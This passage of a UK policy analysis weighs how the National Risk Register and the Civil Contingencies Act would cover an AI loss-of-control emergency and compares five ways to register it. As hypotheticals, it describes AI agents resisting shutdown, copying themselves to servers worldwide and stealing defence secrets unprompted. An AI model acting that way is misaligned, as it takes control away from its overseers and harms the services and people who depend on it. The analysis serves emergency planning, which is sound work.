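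Who takes charge of an emergency may depend more on its scale than on its cause. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office minister James Frith told MPs that his department leads on risks that cut across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The Amber Book, the government's crisis management manual, also gives the Cabinet Office the leading role in catastrophic, whole-system crises. If an AI system disrupted hospitals, banks and ports at once, the Cabinet Office would probably lead the response, whether or not anyone had intended the disruption.

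An MP in the same debate asked where the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz appeared on the register. Frith promised to provide details later, although the government was already coordinating its response to the wider conflict. Officials can respond to a crisis that has no matching entry, but they will have had less reason to rehearse their response.

### The complaint about missing technology risks

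In April 2026 the Green MP Siân Berry and three MPs from other parties complained in a letter that the register omitted an important risk, that a foreign government could use its laws to make a technology supplier cut off or interfere with British systems (Berry, 2026). The register listed related problems, such as reliance on digital platforms, only as chronic risks, but the MPs argued that a foreign government's threat would be a specific, acute event.

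The official answer to such complaints, given in the register, is that its entries are "representative of the risk landscape". A cyber attack entry could therefore stand in for other ways of losing the same service. The MPs anticipated this argument and replied that the protections differ. After an ordinary cyber attack, a company can switch to a backup system, but if a foreign government ordered the disruption, the backup must not depend on technology from that country.

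Their argument also applies to loss of control. If an AI agent resisted being shut down, a hospital could not safely replace it with another copy of the same model. A representative entry is enough for planning ambulances and generators, but not for choosing a backup for the agent. Officials can still find such weaknesses outside the register. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a separate letter that the government continually reviews its dependencies in critical technology supply chains.

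### Whether loss of control would be an emergency in law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives local bodies duties to prepare for emergencies and lets ministers make temporary emergency laws. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) sets out the Act's three kinds of emergency:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in a place in the UK
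- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment of a place in the UK
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

Only the third depends on the cause. For human welfare, the Act lists the harms that count, including death, illness, property damage and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. If an AI system locked staff out of hospital computers across a region, the event could qualify whether the cause was a criminal, a programming error or the system's own behaviour.

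It is less clear whether the Act would cover an AI system that copied itself to servers around the world but had not yet harmed anyone. This would qualify only if it *threatened* serious damage, and ministers might struggle to show this. The Act would probably not cover an AI agent stealing defence secrets without anyone ordering it to, because the theft could seriously damage national security without being war or terrorism or causing any of the listed harms to welfare. The same is true of much ordinary espionage, so this gap isn't specific to AI.

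If a type of event meets the Act's definition of an emergency, police forces, councils and other main responders must assess the risk of it happening and plan for it. Utilities and transport operators have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. Developing AI doesn't bring any of these duties, even though developers might be the only people who know how to stop their systems.

At the national level, by contrast, the lead department system has no basis in the Act and relies on ministers' accountability to Parliament. The Act therefore does not require any department to accept responsibility for loss of control.

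The Cabinet Office sought views on the Act between 14 July and 4 October 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks. It asked whether the definition of an emergency matches how people understand the term, whether more organisations should have duties, and what effects leaving the national arrangements out of the law has had. These questions are general, but the answers could affect AI. For example, Parliament could give developers a duty to share information with emergency planners.

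The review also covers the Act's emergency powers, which ministers have never used. Governments have usually relied on laws for particular sectors, such as energy and water. Ministers can make emergency rules only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and the rules must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. The rules lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days at most, but ministers can then make new ones.

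### Plans and powers for an AI emergency

In February 2026 an MP asked how the government was coordinating preparations for loss of control across departments. Narayan replied on 5 March that many experts took the risk seriously and that AISI was studying whether models could evade human control. He also cited the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. This research may make loss of control less likely, but he named no committee, plan or lead department for responding to an emergency.

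Researchers at RAND had already identified this gap. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, made recommendations on three stages of an emergency:

- *Detection.* Governments and developers lack a shared definition of loss of control and do not agree on the best warning signs. The researchers recommended common criteria, better tests and tracking of computing resources.
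- *Escalation.* There are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers should write escalation procedures and rehearse them, and governments should consider mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Containment.* Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough, especially if a system gains control of large resources before anyone notices. Developers should prepare measures they can use quickly and adapt to different incidents.

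A register entry would help most with detection, because officials would have to agree on what they were scoring. It would help less with escalation, because the worst-case scenario describes an emergency at its most severe, while responders need to know when a small incident has become serious enough to call the Cabinet Office. Officials could set that threshold separately, for example at the first failed attempt to shut down a system that an essential service depends on.

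The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focused on legal powers. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the think tank's September 2025 report said the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and relied too heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. The think tank proposed a law that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during an emergency. It also wanted companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

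The claim that the government lacks powers is slightly too strong, because ministers might be able to use the Civil Contingencies Act if an AI system disrupted hospitals. But the government tells planners not to assume that the Act's powers will be available. Those powers would also do little to get information from companies before an emergency, and they might be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. TIME suggested that the think tank's proposals could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

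MPs and peers have tried to add emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". That wording appears to cover both attacks and failures. Computer Weekly reported that eleven MPs supported the amendment but the government had not endorsed it. Peers later made a similar proposal. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, told ITPro that it would solve only half of the national security problem because Britain also depends on foreign technology.

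Shutting down a data centre could also cut off hospitals and businesses that use it for other purposes. Ministers would need to know in advance which services would fail, and an entry with a detailed scenario would give officials a reason to find out.

The government has begun to seek powers of its own. Howse (2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment the government tabled on 19 October would help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised a government clause that could bring a foreign developer under the bill if a British energy company used the developer's model. Smith warned that Britain depends on quick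 access to such models, partly to defend itself against cyber attacks.

Responsibility for planning is still divided. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has joined the NCSC and AISI in planning for incidents involving AI agents, while the security minister leads a separate programme on cyber defence. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they ran, because companies keep reporting breaches months late.

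### Five ways to register loss of control

The government could keep the present arrangement, in which AI is a chronic risk and the science department has its own AI risk register. Jarvis defended this in his February answer to Parliament. The arrangement means the government doesn't have to publish a doubtful number, and specialists can revise their estimates without waiting for a new edition of the national register. But it leaves local planners without a public scenario, and the same AI-enabled cyber attack may appear in both registers with different scores.

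The case for treating AI only as a chronic risk has also weakened. In October the Cabinet Office said that responding to a major incident involving AI agents would require new expertise and capabilities. Planners can develop these more easily with a scenario to work from.

Officials could instead add loss of control as an accident. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for the UK, but several sources come close. The think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that AI was missing from the acute risks, and gave accidents as one example of the harm it could do. Somani and colleagues define loss of control partly by its "unintended" consequences. China already classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

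An accident entry would give the risk a lead department, a scenario and a place in the capability checks. The main danger is that the score would look more precise than it is. The earlier illustrative figure of 0.5% for an unintended goal, which scores 2, came from multiplying 10% by 5%. If both estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be from 0.06% to 4.5%, so the score could be 1, 2 or 3. Officials would have to publish that uncertainty with the score.

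Paired entries, one for attacks and one for accidents, would let security officials study people who might misuse an AI system while engineers studied faults. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience mentioned both cyber attacks and accidents in 2023, but no one seems to have proposed a pair for loss of control. Many researchers worry about AI systems with unintended goals, which would fit awkwardly in both entries. Each department might leave planning for them to the other, or both might include them and count the same danger twice. Responsibility could also pass from one department to the other during an emergency, once investigators learned the cause.

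A third category for autonomous systems would solve that problem by letting officials use a two-year period and combine the kinds of evidence they use for accidents and attacks. No source appears to support a new category in the register, although Australia's review of the Medicare breach found that procedures for malicious cyber activity did not suit a novel AI incident.

Such a category would be hard to define. Criminals increasingly use AI agents, and officials would have to decide how independently an agent must act before an attack counts as an autonomous system risk. The new heading might also cause alarm, because newspapers could present a worst-case scenario as a forecast. That possibility justifies explaining the entry carefully, but it is a weak reason to leave the entry out, since the government already publishes a pandemic scenario with up to 840,000 deaths.

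The last option is to define an entry only by its consequences, such as the loss of several essential digital services at once. No one seems to have proposed this specifically for loss of control, but it fits the government's planning for common consequences and most of the Act's definition of an emergency. It would also let hospitals prepare before experts agree on whether an AI system can have intentions.

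However, an entry like this could hide a growing danger. Suppose that over five years there is a 3% chance of such a disruption from ordinary faults, 4% from attackers and 0.5% from loss of control. If these are independent, the combined chance is 7.3%, which scores 4. If the chance from loss of control rises to 2%, the combined chance becomes 8.7%, which still scores 4. Ambulance plans might not need to change, but developers and regulators would need to know that the AI risk had quadrupled.

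Officials could avoid this by using one entry for the shared consequences and estimating each cause separately within it. One lead department would be responsible for the whole entry, and planners would have at least one scenario in which an AI system resists being shut down. Officials would keep the advantages of planning for consequences and still see that different causes need different backups and defences. The government is already reviewing the NSRA's method, including whether to consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027.
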